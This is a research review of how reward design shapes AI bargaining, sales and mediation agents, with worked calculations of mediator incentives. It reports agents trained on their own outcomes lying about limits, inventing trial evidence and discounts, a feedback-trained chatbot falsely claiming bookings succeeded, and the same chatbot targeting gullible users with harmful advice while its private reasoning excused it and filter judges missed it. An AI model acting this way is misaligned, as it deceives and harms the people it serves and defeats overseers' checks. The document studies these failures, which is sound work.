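Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measure honesty about limits in *Used Car Salesbots?*. Their buyer and seller agents haggle over groceries and household goods for up to six rounds, and in some negotiations only one agent knows the other's limit. A judge model that can see both limits rates the informed agent from 0 to 4. An outright lie scores 0, a misleading but technically true statement scores 1, and withholding information without lying scores 2. An agent that is open about its limit while still pursuing its own interest scores 3, and one that helps the other side at its own expense scores 4.

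Five models that had received no bargaining training averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 when they were the informed party. They seldom lied outright but often misled. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. Misleading their partners did not get them better deals. When the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only its own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 29% of the surplus as the seller and 70% as the buyer. The informed agents tended to concede when partners who did not know how little room there was made ambitious offers.

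Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents on their own profit. The agents became better at bargaining and less honest, a pattern that held in several training configurations. This is the most direct evidence that an own-outcome reward encourages dishonesty about limits. The study also complicates the encouraging result from training in pairs. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the pair settled into aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and produced less total surplus than the untrained models had. Every negotiation had a zone of possible agreement, so the lost surplus must have come from failures to agree. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the task. Dividing several objects lets each side give up what it values least, whereas in haggling over one price every gain for one side is a loss for the other.

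Another way to measure deception is to look at its effect on the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, asked how far the listener's beliefs were from the truth before and after a conversation. If φ is the list of true facts, b₀ the listener's initial beliefs, b₁ its final beliefs and n the number of things the speaker said, their measure is

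(|φ − b₁| − |φ − b₀|)/n

where the bars mean the total difference across all the facts. A positive result means that the conversation left the listener further from the truth. A speaker can therefore score badly without saying anything false, for example by mentioning only the good features of a house. The measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deception, higher than the four alternatives that the researchers tested.

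They applied it to eight models in four settings. The models were on average least deceptive in the 2017 division task, and telling them to maximise their own score on that task made them less deceptive still. The researchers suggest that a clear goal suppressed misleading talk, though they also found that most of the models were poor at the task and tended to reply literally. A weak negotiator may be honest only because it lacks the skill to gain from deception.

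Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to persuade a buyer to visit a house. Their most successful attempt to reduce deception used reinforcement learning and lowered the deception score to 0.11, which is 77.6% below the 0.49 of the standard instruction-trained version. Its task score was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the standard version, although both scores varied widely between dialogues. A version trained only to maximise the task score scored 0.44 for deception, about the same as the 0.42 of the model it started from. However, its task score was also only 0.40, lower than before training. Because the training did not make the model better at its task, the result is weak evidence that rewarding success would be harmless when such training works.

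The training did work in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which used criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model acts as the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and another acts as a juror who reports a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward is the increase in that probability. Like an agreement reward, this encourages the agent to move another party, regardless of how it does so.

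With a stubborn juror, who began at a probability of 10%, the average increase grew with training from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. The models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to inventing more than six. By the end of training, the smaller model invented evidence in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror and in 73% of trials with a juror who began at 50%. The habit carried over to the house-selling task, which was not part of their training.

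Some of these inventions were mistakes rather than lies. Wei, Desai and colleagues later showed the models their own fabricated claims and asked whether each was an accurate fact about the case. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising a given set of fabrications, and they did worse when questioned in the middle of the trial than outside it. However, teaching them to recognise fabrications almost perfectly barely reduced their use of misleading or coercive tactics. Penalising those tactics in the reward cut the number per trial by more than half, but the juror's movement then rose by only about 27% during training. The penalty was less effective against distortions of fact than against coercive language.

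The reward favoured both honest and dishonest tactics. Inventing evidence, pressing the juror to change their mind, arguing logically and anchoring were all among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief. Training strengthened whatever changed the juror's belief, including false claims, which were easy to find.

### Agents that sell

Sales agents are another test, because their developers usually reward them for getting a customer to say yes. In a second task, Wang and colleagues trained agents to phone car buyers and persuade them to accept follow-up contact on the messaging app WeChat. Four fifths of the reward depended on the call's outcome, which makes it closer to an agreement reward than any reward in the price experiments. A judge model checked the agents' claims against the customer information given to the agents.

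After imitating real sales calls, the 9-billion-parameter agent had a false-claim rate of 2.5%. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 8.5% and 13.5%, depending on the practice partner. The version that learned alongside its customer model had the 8.5% rate and persuaded the most customers. The smaller agent's rate started at 10.3% and hardly changed with one fixed partner, but it rose to 25.5% with another and to 28.6% when the agent and customer learned together. Training the agent and customer together therefore made both sizes of agent more successful but did not reliably keep them truthful.

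*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a much smaller effect in written sales pitches. Two models wrote pairs of pitches for electronic goods, simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the models on the chosen pitches. The paper reports a 14.0% relative rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% to 2.60% of one model's pitches. In the other model, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under one training method, while its success with customers hardly improved. Both models had instructions to stay truthful. Real people who compared pitches from before and after training preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, a pitch is a single message, so the customer cannot question it or refuse and wait for a better offer.

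Models also make false promises without any training to sell. The benchmark *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) found that sales agents occasionally invented discounts to win a customer, despite explicit instructions to keep to the guidelines. In the experiments in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), a single instruction to sell made a model propose next steps more often but also make commitments with no basis. The seller's employer may then have to either honour a discount it never approved or disappoint the customer. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gave model salespeople 20 different personalities, from ruthless to loyal, and had a buyer ask about a product's rumoured drawback. The more honest salespeople received lower sales scores. If honesty reduces sales even before training, rewarding sales during training would favour less honest behaviour.

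### Is bluffing about a limit deception?

Whether "I can go no higher" was deceptive depends partly on the definition of deception, and Abdulhai and colleagues review several from philosophers. Under the traditional definition, causing someone to believe something false, the cologne buyer's claim was deceptive if the seller believed it. Other philosophers require the speaker to intend the false belief. Whether a language model intends anything is debatable, although in its private reasoning the buyer mentioned its higher budget and planned to use the offer as pressure. Some broader definitions include letting someone keep a false belief, which would make nearly all bargaining deceptive, since both sides normally keep their limits to themselves.

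People who see the bluff as ordinary bargaining can point out that both sides know the other has a private limit and a reason to misstate it. A sensible seller therefore gives such claims little weight and is free to ask for more. The cologne seller bluffed about its limit, and the person who claimed to have no use for the ball was bluffing too. An agent that tells the truth to opponents like these may fail the person it represents, as the untrained buyer did when it announced its budget and paid all of it.

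The opposing view is that the bluff makes money only when the other side believes it. The cologne seller noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, and then decided to accept. Defending the bluff as customary also assumes that everyone knows the custom. Someone selling a used bicycle to a program may expect software to report its budget accurately, which would put them at a disadvantage that two experienced hagglers don't have.

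The second view seems stronger when people negotiate with programs and have not been told to expect bluffing. Even those who accept bluffs about limits have reason to worry about the training, because a reward based on the agent's own outcome does not distinguish such bluffs from other lies. If saying "I can go no higher" lowers the price, training reinforces it, and training will also reinforce an invented rival offer or a false claim about the goods if it lowers the price. A developer who wants to allow the bluff but forbid the other lies has to write that distinction into the reward. Wei, Desai and colleagues drew a similar line by classing anchoring as acceptable and false information as unacceptable. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* proposes rewarding a sales agent for suitable progress with a customer and subtracting a penalty for misrepresentation, with minimum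 standards for the product's fit and the evidence behind each claim. The researchers have not trained an agent this way.

An agent can also keep its limit private without lying about it. The cologne buyer could have offered $30, refused to go higher and said nothing about whether it could pay more, which would score 2 rather than 0 on Miceli-Barone and colleagues' scale. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the seller would still have accepted, so being honest could have cost the buyer anything from nothing to the full $26 it saved.

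## Whether trained negotiators take more from those who yield

A more stubborn seller in the cologne example might have held out for more than 30 dollars. A negotiator's gains therefore depend partly on how readily the other side yields, and an agent trained on those gains might learn to look for people who yield easily.

An agent can also take more from a yielding party without detecting that the party is yielding. Suppose the bicycle seller, with a floor of 40 dollars, always opens at 60 and comes down by 2 each round. Two buyers would each pay up to 60, and both open at 36. One raises its offer by 4 each round and meets the seller at 52, while the other raises its offer by 1 and meets the seller at 44. The seller gains 12 dollars from the first buyer and 4 from the second, although it followed the same rule with both.

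A seller that adapted would notice the quick buyer's offers rising and hold its price at 58 until the buyer reached it. A seller with several buyers could also spend its time on whichever one was raising its offers fastest. Unequal results are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to exploit people who yield. Stronger evidence would be a change in the agent's behaviour, either in what it says to a party or in which party it addresses.

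### Strong and weak models in one tournament

Bergemann and colleagues had five general-purpose models bargain with one another: DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. All five had the same instructions, which recommended ambitious opening offers and forbade deals at a loss.

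Sellers other than GPT-4.1 also broke that rule when o3 was the buyer. When there was no zone of possible agreement, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold below its floor in 9.5% of negotiations, close to GPT-4.1's 11.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 2%, and o3 never sold below its floor to a copy of itself. As a buyer, o3 almost never paid more than its limit.

Across all five buyers, the weaker sellers, GPT-4.1 and Flash, had average rates of loss-making sales of 2.3% and 1.9%. These are exactly a fifth of their rates with o3, so neither model sold at a loss to the other four buyers. How readily a party yields depends partly on its opponent, so a test against a mild negotiator may not show how an agent will behave with a strong one.

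The division of the surplus varied as widely. o3 took 88.4% of it when selling to Flash and 67.7% when selling to a copy of itself. It opened at about three times its cost, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs, and then made larger concessions than any other seller. Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It gave up about two thirds of its remaining surplus each round and spent the fewest rounds bargaining. Despite this, its deal rate of 86.4% was the lowest of any buyer. As a seller, however, Flash did about as well as GPT-4.1, so its readiness to yield was not a fixed trait.

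Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's method as price discrimination, which means charging each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. They say the seller discovers this amount through its sequence of offers. The prices fit this account, but they would also fit a seller that started high and came down at the same pace with everyone, like the one in the bicycle example. The tournament also provides little evidence about the effect of any particular reward, because the five models differ in size, design and training, and the researchers did not train any of them for the contest. It does show that skilled bargainers take more from weak opponents and can sometimes push them past their limits.

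The models that Bergemann and colleagues trained provide some evidence to the contrary. Their opponents, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, made almost no loss-making deals at any stage of training. Such deals were clearly possible, since o3 had pushed GPT-4.1 below its floor. The researchers find the result unsurprising because the reward measured the agent's own surplus and gave it no signal to pressure opponents.

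That explanation holds only beyond the opponent's limit. Inside the zone of possible agreement, every dollar the opponent concedes is a dollar gained, so the reward does encourage pressure. A price beyond the limit scores no higher than a price at the limit, because the utility score stops at 1. Where no zone exists, there is no surplus to share. The reward therefore encouraged the agents to push the price to the opponent's limit but not past it. They were also too weak to do this, since their surplus shares after reinforcement learning were about the same as before any training. Their failure to push opponents into losses is therefore poor evidence about what a more capable agent would do.

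### Sellers who beg, insult or refuse

Liu and colleagues trained a much stronger buyer and tested it with sellers of different temperaments, which they set by adding a short passage to the seller's instructions. A "begging" seller was to act sad and desperate and plead for a better deal at every turn. An "insulting" one was to use threats and harsh language, and an "unyielding" one was to refuse almost every offer. A neutral seller had no such passage. Each buyer bargained over each of 128 products four times.

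The table compares the trained buyer with the same model before training and with a much larger general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode. The rewards follow the buyer's training formula, which scores failed talks as 0.

| Seller | Trained buyer, published surplus share | Trained buyer, deal rate | Trained buyer, average reward | Untrained buyer, average reward | DeepSeek-V3.1, average reward |
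|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84 | 92.0% | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 76.6% | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 73.2% | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| Unyielding | 0.13 | 40.0% | 0.12 | −0.37 | −0.02 |

The published surplus shares are not comparable from row to row. For neutral sellers, the share multiplied by the deal rate gives 0.77, which equals the average reward, as expected if the share covers only completed deals. For begging sellers, the same calculation gives 0.54, but the average reward was 0.70, so their published share may already count failed talks as zero. The average reward is the safer measure because failed talks are counted the same way in every row.

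On that measure, the trained buyer took most from the neutral sellers and least from the unyielding ones. The other two buyers did too, so this order did not come from the training. Training did change the size of the gains. The untrained buyer's losses with unyielding sellers came almost entirely from exceeding its budget, which it did in 36.7% of those talks. With budget penalties excluded, training added about 0.65 to the average reward with neutral sellers, 0.64 with begging ones, 0.47 with insulting ones and 0.13 with unyielding ones.

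Training with an own-outcome reward led this buyer to take much more from flexible sellers but only a little more from unyielding ones. Any improvement in bargaining would probably produce the same pattern, since a seller that refuses nearly every offer leaves little to win. The trained buyer still closed 40% of its talks with unyielding sellers, compared with under 1% before training and about 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Liu and colleagues do not report whether it opened lower or conceded more slowly with the flexible sellers, which would be evidence that it adapted to the seller.

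The begging sellers are the closest to a vulnerable party, but their instructions made them desperate for a higher price rather than ready to accept a lower one. Liu and colleagues argue that general-purpose models respond to such pleading with "artificial empathy" and concede too much, but the figures give this little support. Compared with neutral sellers, begging sellers reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's reward by 13%, the trained buyer's by 9%, and GPT-5.4's, with high reasoning effort, by only 5%. The general-purpose models earned less than the trained buyer from begging sellers mainly because they earned less from all sellers.

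Among sellers who made a deal, those who begged may even have got worse terms than neutral ones. If the published deal rates are right, the trained buyer earned about 0.91 per completed deal with begging sellers and 0.83 with neutral ones. This is uncertain because the published shares are inconsistent. But the reward gave the buyer no reason to pay a desperate seller more, unless the seller would otherwise have walked away.

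### Choosing which buyer to pursue

A seller with several buyers must also decide whom to talk to. In their follow-up study, Liu and colleagues gave a seller seven messages to divide among three buyers, with at most three for each. One buyer's budget was between 40% and 55% of the list price, another's between 65% and 80%, and the third's between 100% and 115%. The seller could not see these budgets or tell which buyer was which. The researchers kept every opening offer between 25% and 30% of the list price so that these offers would reveal little about the budgets.

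One of their examples is a stroller caddy that cost the seller $18.75 and was listed at $34.99. The buyers' budgets were $17.64, $38.37 and $25.83, and their opening bids were all close to $10. The trained seller demanded the full list price from each in turn and claimed it could not accept less. The buyer with the $38.37 budget raised its bid to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. Before training, the same model had talked to only one buyer and sold the caddy for $19.

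On products not used in training, the trained seller made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer, up from 57.1% before training. For eleven other models, the figure was between 34.6% and 52.0%. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort sold to the richest buyer in only 38.2% of its deals, even though it contacted nearly all the buyers.

The seller learned this skill late. Between training steps 12 and 30, while it was still learning to close deals, it contacted fewer buyers and sold to whichever one was closest to accepting. It made about 56% of its deals with the richest buyer at step 30 and about 97% by step 60. A seller rewarded for agreement would have no reason to stop selling to the easiest buyer.

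In the final result, the seller found the buyer with the most money, but this does not prove that it learned to find the buyer most willing to yield. It made the same demand of every buyer and watched whose offers rose, which is also how one would look for a buyer willing to yield. In this experiment the richest buyer was usually also the one who yielded most, because one model played all three buyers and they differed mainly in budget. The researchers did not include a rich buyer who refused to move or a poorer one who quickly rose to its limit. With such buyers, a seller that follows rising offers could easily choose the wrong one.

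The skill also weakened when the market changed. Liu and colleagues tested the seller with five buyers, nine messages, budgets between 40% and 115% of the list price, and uncontrolled opening bids. The seller made 70.7% of its deals with the richest buyer. GPT-5.1 without reasoning reached 69.1% while contacting barely more than one buyer per negotiation. It could do this by pursuing the highest opening bid, which came from the richest buyer 63.7% of the time. The trained seller's advantage in this market was mostly in price, as its deals captured 77% of the range between cost and list price, compared with 26% for GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

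An agent can choose whom to pursue without harming anyone. The buyer of the stroller caddy paid nearly $6 less than its budget, and one of the buyers the seller dropped could not have covered the cost. Any harm comes from how the agent treats the party it chose.

### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

The clearest case of an AI system learning to treat susceptible people differently comes from outside bargaining. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to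 follow and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

The chatbot counselled people with harmful habits, booked tickets and hotels, advised people considering something risky, and answered political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings, often within a few rounds. In the second, the booking system always failed, but users could not see the error and gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

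In those first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the counselling setting more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their drinking, gambling or theft, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user's background, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

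A calculation shows why so few users were enough. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 4 points but lowers everyone else's by 4. A chatbot that could not tell users apart would lose 3.84 points on average by encouraging everyone, so training would suppress the behaviour. A chatbot that can tell them apart can encourage only the gameable users, gaining 4 points from each and losing nothing with the rest. If gameable users are rarer, the chatbot has fewer chances to learn this, but encouraging only them still earns the highest ratings.

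In further tests, half of the users were gameable. In one version, the notes did not mention gullibility, and the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot still learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible. The researchers suggest that mentioning gullibility may have made the safety-trained model more careful.

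In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, so such targeting can also harm people who would never have rewarded it. This version is closer to a negotiation, because a negotiator usually knows nothing about the other side's character at first but sees every concession.

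### Why the remedies only partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the chatbot's behaviour in the counselling setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, a filter stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often missed this subtler behaviour, even though the researchers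 had told it that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the counselling setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones.

Standard tests did not reliably expose the problem either. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety examples improved the scores of harmful models without making their counselling much safer.

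A developer who checked only an AI negotiator's average results could be misled in the same way. If an agent took 90% of the surplus from one opponent in fifty and 50% from everyone else, its average share would be 50.8%. To detect the difference, the developer would have to group the results by how readily each opponent conceded.

Reading the model's reasoning would not necessarily reveal whether it takes more from those who yield. When the researchers gave a trained chatbot a private space to plan its replies, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A negotiator that pressed a yielding party for more might similarly describe this as helping the party reach a deal.

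The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including how gameable users would rate the chatbot. The experiments show what training can do with such users, but not how many real people resemble them. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. But they did find similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

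Later work has focused on measurement. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) covers how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users of AI assistants. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. They separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much participants' beliefs and decisions changed. Separate measures help in studying targeting, because a model that uses the same tactics with everyone may still mainly sway the people who are easiest to persuade.

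### How far the chatbot resembles a negotiator

The chatbot learned to target people when its training included both susceptible and resistant users and it had some way to tell them apart. Bargaining experiments often lack such a mix of opponents. Bergemann and colleagues trained their agents against GPT-4.1 alone, and Liu and colleagues trained their first buyer against a single neutral seller. An agent that always practises with the same opponent has little chance to learn that some opponents yield more than others. It may instead learn one habit and use it on everyone, as the 2017 Facebook agents did when they kept repeating their demands to people who then walked away.

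If a negotiator were rewarded for its own outcome and trained against varied opponents, it would have much the same incentive as the chatbot had. Pressing a firm opponent risks losing the deal, just as encouraging an ordinary user's bad habit risked a low rating, while pressing a yielding opponent brings a better price. The negotiator would therefore earn the most reward by holding out against opponents who yield and compromising with those who don't. It could also easily tell which opponents yield, because their offers are numbers that it can see rise or fall.

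The comparison with the chatbot is weaker on harm. The chatbot's reward was the user's approval, and a gameable user approved of advice that was bad for them. A negotiator's reward is the price, and the other side's loss is limited as long as it refuses any deal worse than its reservation value. A yielding seller who still gets more than its floor has made a poor bargain but is better off than with no deal. The danger is greater for parties that can be pushed past their limits, as GPT-4.1 and Flash were by o3, or that do not know what their limits should be.

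The number of people who must agree also matters. The chatbot needed only one user's approval, and the seller with three buyers needed only one of them to accept, so it could abandon any buyer who refused to concede. A mediator cannot abandon the firmer party, because both parties must sign a settlement. But it can choose which party to try to persuade next, and it may have seen how each responded to the same arguments.

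## Why a mediator paid only for agreement would press the pliable party, and when it would not

A calculation for an invented dispute, using illustrative numbers, can show how rewarding agreement affects which party a mediator chooses to persuade.

### A dispute over 100 units

Parties A and B must divide 100 units. A demands 70 and B demands 50, so their demands must fall by 20 in total before they can agree. Each turn the mediator spends persuading A lowers A's demand by 1, and each turn it spends persuading B lowers B's demand by 4, so B is the pliable party. The mediator's reward for a deal after n turns is 0.9ⁿ, so each turn reduces it by a tenth.

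| Whom the mediator persuades | Turns | A's share | B's share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 5 | 70 | 30 | 0.59 |
| A and B alternately | 8 | 66 | 34 | 0.43 |
| Both, until each has conceded 10 | 13 | 60 | 40 | 0.25 |
| A only | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.12 |

The mediator needs a whole turn to get A to concede one unit, but only a quarter of a turn to get the same from B. Spending a turn on B instead of A therefore always brings the parties closer to a deal, so a mediator that maximises this reward never tries to persuade A.

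Even a mediator that alternates between the parties gets 16 units of concessions from B and only 4 from A. A mediator that presses only B gets 4 more units from B. An unequal result is therefore weak evidence that the mediator has singled anyone out, as it is with trained negotiators.

If the reward does not shrink over time and there are enough turns, all four approaches earn a reward of 1, so the mediator has no reason to favor or avoid pressing B. The preference for pressing B comes from the penalty for delay.

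### How time acquires a price

Even if the reward does not shrink with delay, the mediator can have reason to press B. If it has only ten turns, it must spend at least four of them on B to reach agreement, and A will concede at most 6 units. A risk of collapse has a similar effect. If the talks have a 2% chance of breaking down at each turn, pressing only B succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 67% for pressing only A.

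Wei and colleagues trained their mediator with a very weak discount of 0.999 per turn. With that discount, pressing only B in the invented dispute would earn a reward of 0.995, and pressing only A would earn 0.980. The limit of 20 turns per dialogue probably mattered more, because it included the parties' messages and left the mediator about ten turns. Reinforcement learning did not teach the mediator to settle faster, since successful dialogues averaged about 9.1 turns before it and 9.4 after. The average across all dialogues fell from 11.6 turns to 10.3 because fewer of them failed and ran to the limit.

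Wei and colleagues also rewarded the mediator during the talks. After each of its turns, a judge model rated the situation as worse, unchanged, improved or resolved, and the software converted the rating into a number. Such a reward can favour pressing either party. Suppose an improvement earns 0.5, no change earns 0 and a resolution earns 1. Pressing only B then earns about 3, from four improvements and a resolution. Pressing only A earns about 10.5 if the judge counts each one-unit concession as an improvement, but only 1 if it counts none of them. The reward would therefore encourage long talks with the stubborn party if the judge counts small concessions, and pressing the pliable party if it counts only large ones.

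### Choosing terms when acceptance is uncertain

Some mediators propose terms instead of wearing down demands. Suppose the mediator offers x units to A and the rest to B, and each party has a threshold, an offer it is as likely to accept as to refuse. Call the thresholds a and b. If the chance of acceptance rises along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve centred on the threshold, the chance that both accept is

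1/(1 + e^(−k(x − a))) × 1/(1 + e^(−k(100 − x − b)))

where k sets how steep the curves are. At the best terms, moving a little more to A would raise A's chance of accepting by the same proportion as it lowered B's. When the curves are equally steep, this happens only if both offers are equally far from the thresholds, which gives

x = (100 + a − b)/2

Thresholds of 60 and 30 leave a surplus of 10 units, and the best proposal gives each party 5, for a split of 65 to 35. If k is 0.2, each party accepts with a probability of 73%, and both accept 53% of the time. A split of 70 to 30 would lower the joint chance to 44%. The agreement reward therefore gives this mediator a reason to share the surplus equally.

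But the mediator can only work with the thresholds the parties show. If A would accept as little as 50 but acts as though its threshold were 60, the best proposal moves from 60–40 to 65–35. A gains half the amount by which it exaggerates, at B's expense. A pliable party that reveals its threshold honestly will do worse than one that hides it.

The steepness of the curves matters too. Suppose the thresholds are 60 and 40, which add up to the whole amount, and A's chance of accepting changes four times as sharply with the terms as B's (k is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B). The proposal most likely to produce agreement is then about 64 to 36, with a 33% chance, compared with 25% at 60–40. The mediator takes from B because B's answer depends less on the exact amount.

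### When pressing the pliable party stops paying

The simplest protection for B is a reservation value that it knows and keeps to. If B will never accept less than 40, the mediator can get only 10 units from it and must get the other 10 from A, so they settle at 60–40 after 13 turns. This protection depends entirely on B's refusal, because a mediator that could talk B down to 30 would earn 0.59 instead of 0.25, even though B would be worse off than without a deal.

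B may also leave if the mediator presses too hard. Suppose B walks out with probability w each time the mediator presses it, while A never does. The expected reward from pressing only B is then (0.9 × (1 − w))⁵, and pressing only A still earns 0.9²⁰. The two are equal when w is about 27%, so with this heavy discount the mediator does better by pressing B unless B is very likely to leave. With a discount of 0.999, pressing A becomes better once w exceeds about 0.3%. The more heavily the reward is discounted for delay, the more risk of losing B the mediator will accept. If A is the one likely to walk out, the mediator has a further reason to press B.

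Testing whether A is bluffing can also increase the mediator's expected reward. Suppose the mediator asks A for evidence for three turns, and a bluffing A then drops its demand by 20. The reward is 0.73 if A was bluffing. If A was sincere, the mediator has lost three turns and must then press B, for a reward of 0.43. Asking for evidence has a higher expected reward than pressing B immediately if the chance of a bluff is above about 54%.

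Flexible bargainers may often pretend that they cannot move. *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning, 2019) analyses a model in which some bargainers never change their demands and the flexible ones imitate them. A bargainer that reveals it is flexible must concede everything, so both sides hold out and lose time. A mediator can help by asking each side privately whether it would accept a compromise.

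This works poorly if the mediator always announces a deal as soon as both sides accept. A party that has accepted and hears nothing can infer that the other refused and is probably inflexible. It then has more reason to give in, so the other side has less reason to accept the compromise. Fanning shows that a mediator can do better by sometimes not announcing a deal that both have accepted, because silence is then weaker evidence of a refusal. Fanning concludes that mediators should not have incentives to reach early agreements, and suggests that this may help explain why they usually charge by the hour. Discounting the agreement reward over time would create such an incentive.

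Which party the mediator presses also depends on its powers. If a law or an employer's policy fixes the terms at 60–40, the mediator has to bring each party down by 10 units, which takes ten turns with A and three with B, so it spends most of its effort on A, the stubborn party. In a dispute over several issues, such as the house and the holidays in a divorce, the mediator can instead suggest that each party give up what it values less.

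### Whether the parties would believe such a mediator

Mediators often press a party by warning it about the other side. In the invented dispute, the mediator might tell B that A will never move and that the talks will fail unless B concedes. The warning works only if B believes it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that B has no reason to believe a mediator that only wants a deal.

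In Kydd's model, two states dispute a territory. The first prefers the present division to war, but does not know whether the second does. It makes one offer, and the second state either accepts or fights. Before the offer, a mediator receives imperfect information about the second state's willingness to fight and reports to the first. If the first state believes the second is ready to fight, it offers more, and war becomes less likely. A mediator that cares only about avoiding war will therefore always warn that the second is ready to fight, whatever it has learned. The first state knows this, so it learns nothing from the warning and ignores it.

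Kydd's illustrative values show how strong the temptation to lie is. The second state holds 40% of the territory, and the mediator's information is right 60% of the time. Suppose it suggests that the second state will not fight. If the mediator reports this honestly and the first state believes it, Kydd's formulas give an offer of 50% and a 20% chance of war. If the mediator falsely warns of a fight, the offer rises to about 58% and the chance of war falls to about 3%.

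A mediator that also cares about the first state's share has a reason to be honest, because a false warning makes that state give up territory. With the same values, and if war is equally bad for the mediator and the first state, the mediator is credible only if it cares between about 0.78 and 1.38 times as much about that share as the first state does. A mediator that cares less gives false warnings to avoid war, and one that cares more hides real dangers to avoid a concession.

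Kydd illustrates the argument with two mediations. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." Haig later admitted to sympathising with Britain. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and Russian officials warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms, and Kydd attributes this to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia.

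These cases fit the claim that people distrust a mediator who favours their opponent. Neither mediator was neutral, so the cases do not test Kydd's more surprising claim about mediators who favour nobody. There are also other explanations for Milosevic's decision. Serbia had already been bombed for months, and Kydd acknowledges a rival view that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and that the threat of invasion was unimportant.

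If Kydd is right, a pliable party that knows how the mediator is rewarded should become less pliable. If B's concessions fell from 4 units per turn to 1, the mediator would have no reason to press B rather than A. But B may not know about the reward, and it may yield for other reasons, such as fatigue or a good legal argument. Kydd's model covers only warnings about the other side's resolve, not the proposals, flattery, threats and inducements that mediators also use. Mediation as a whole can bring about settlements. In an experiment cited by Fanning, 89% of families randomly assigned to mediation in contested custody cases settled out of court, compared with 28% of the others.

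### Replies to Kydd

*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its model and its data on international disputes both indicate that impartial mediators generally outperform biased ones. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005) attributes the disagreement to definitions. Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care about the terms, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers terms that lie between the two possible settlements. In both models, a mediator concerned only with avoiding war is ineffective. A mediator rewarded for agreement regardless of the terms fits that description, so the dispute over bias gives little reason to expect it to be effective. *Biased Mediation* adds that biased mediators can be as effective as unbiased ones once the parties have accepted them.

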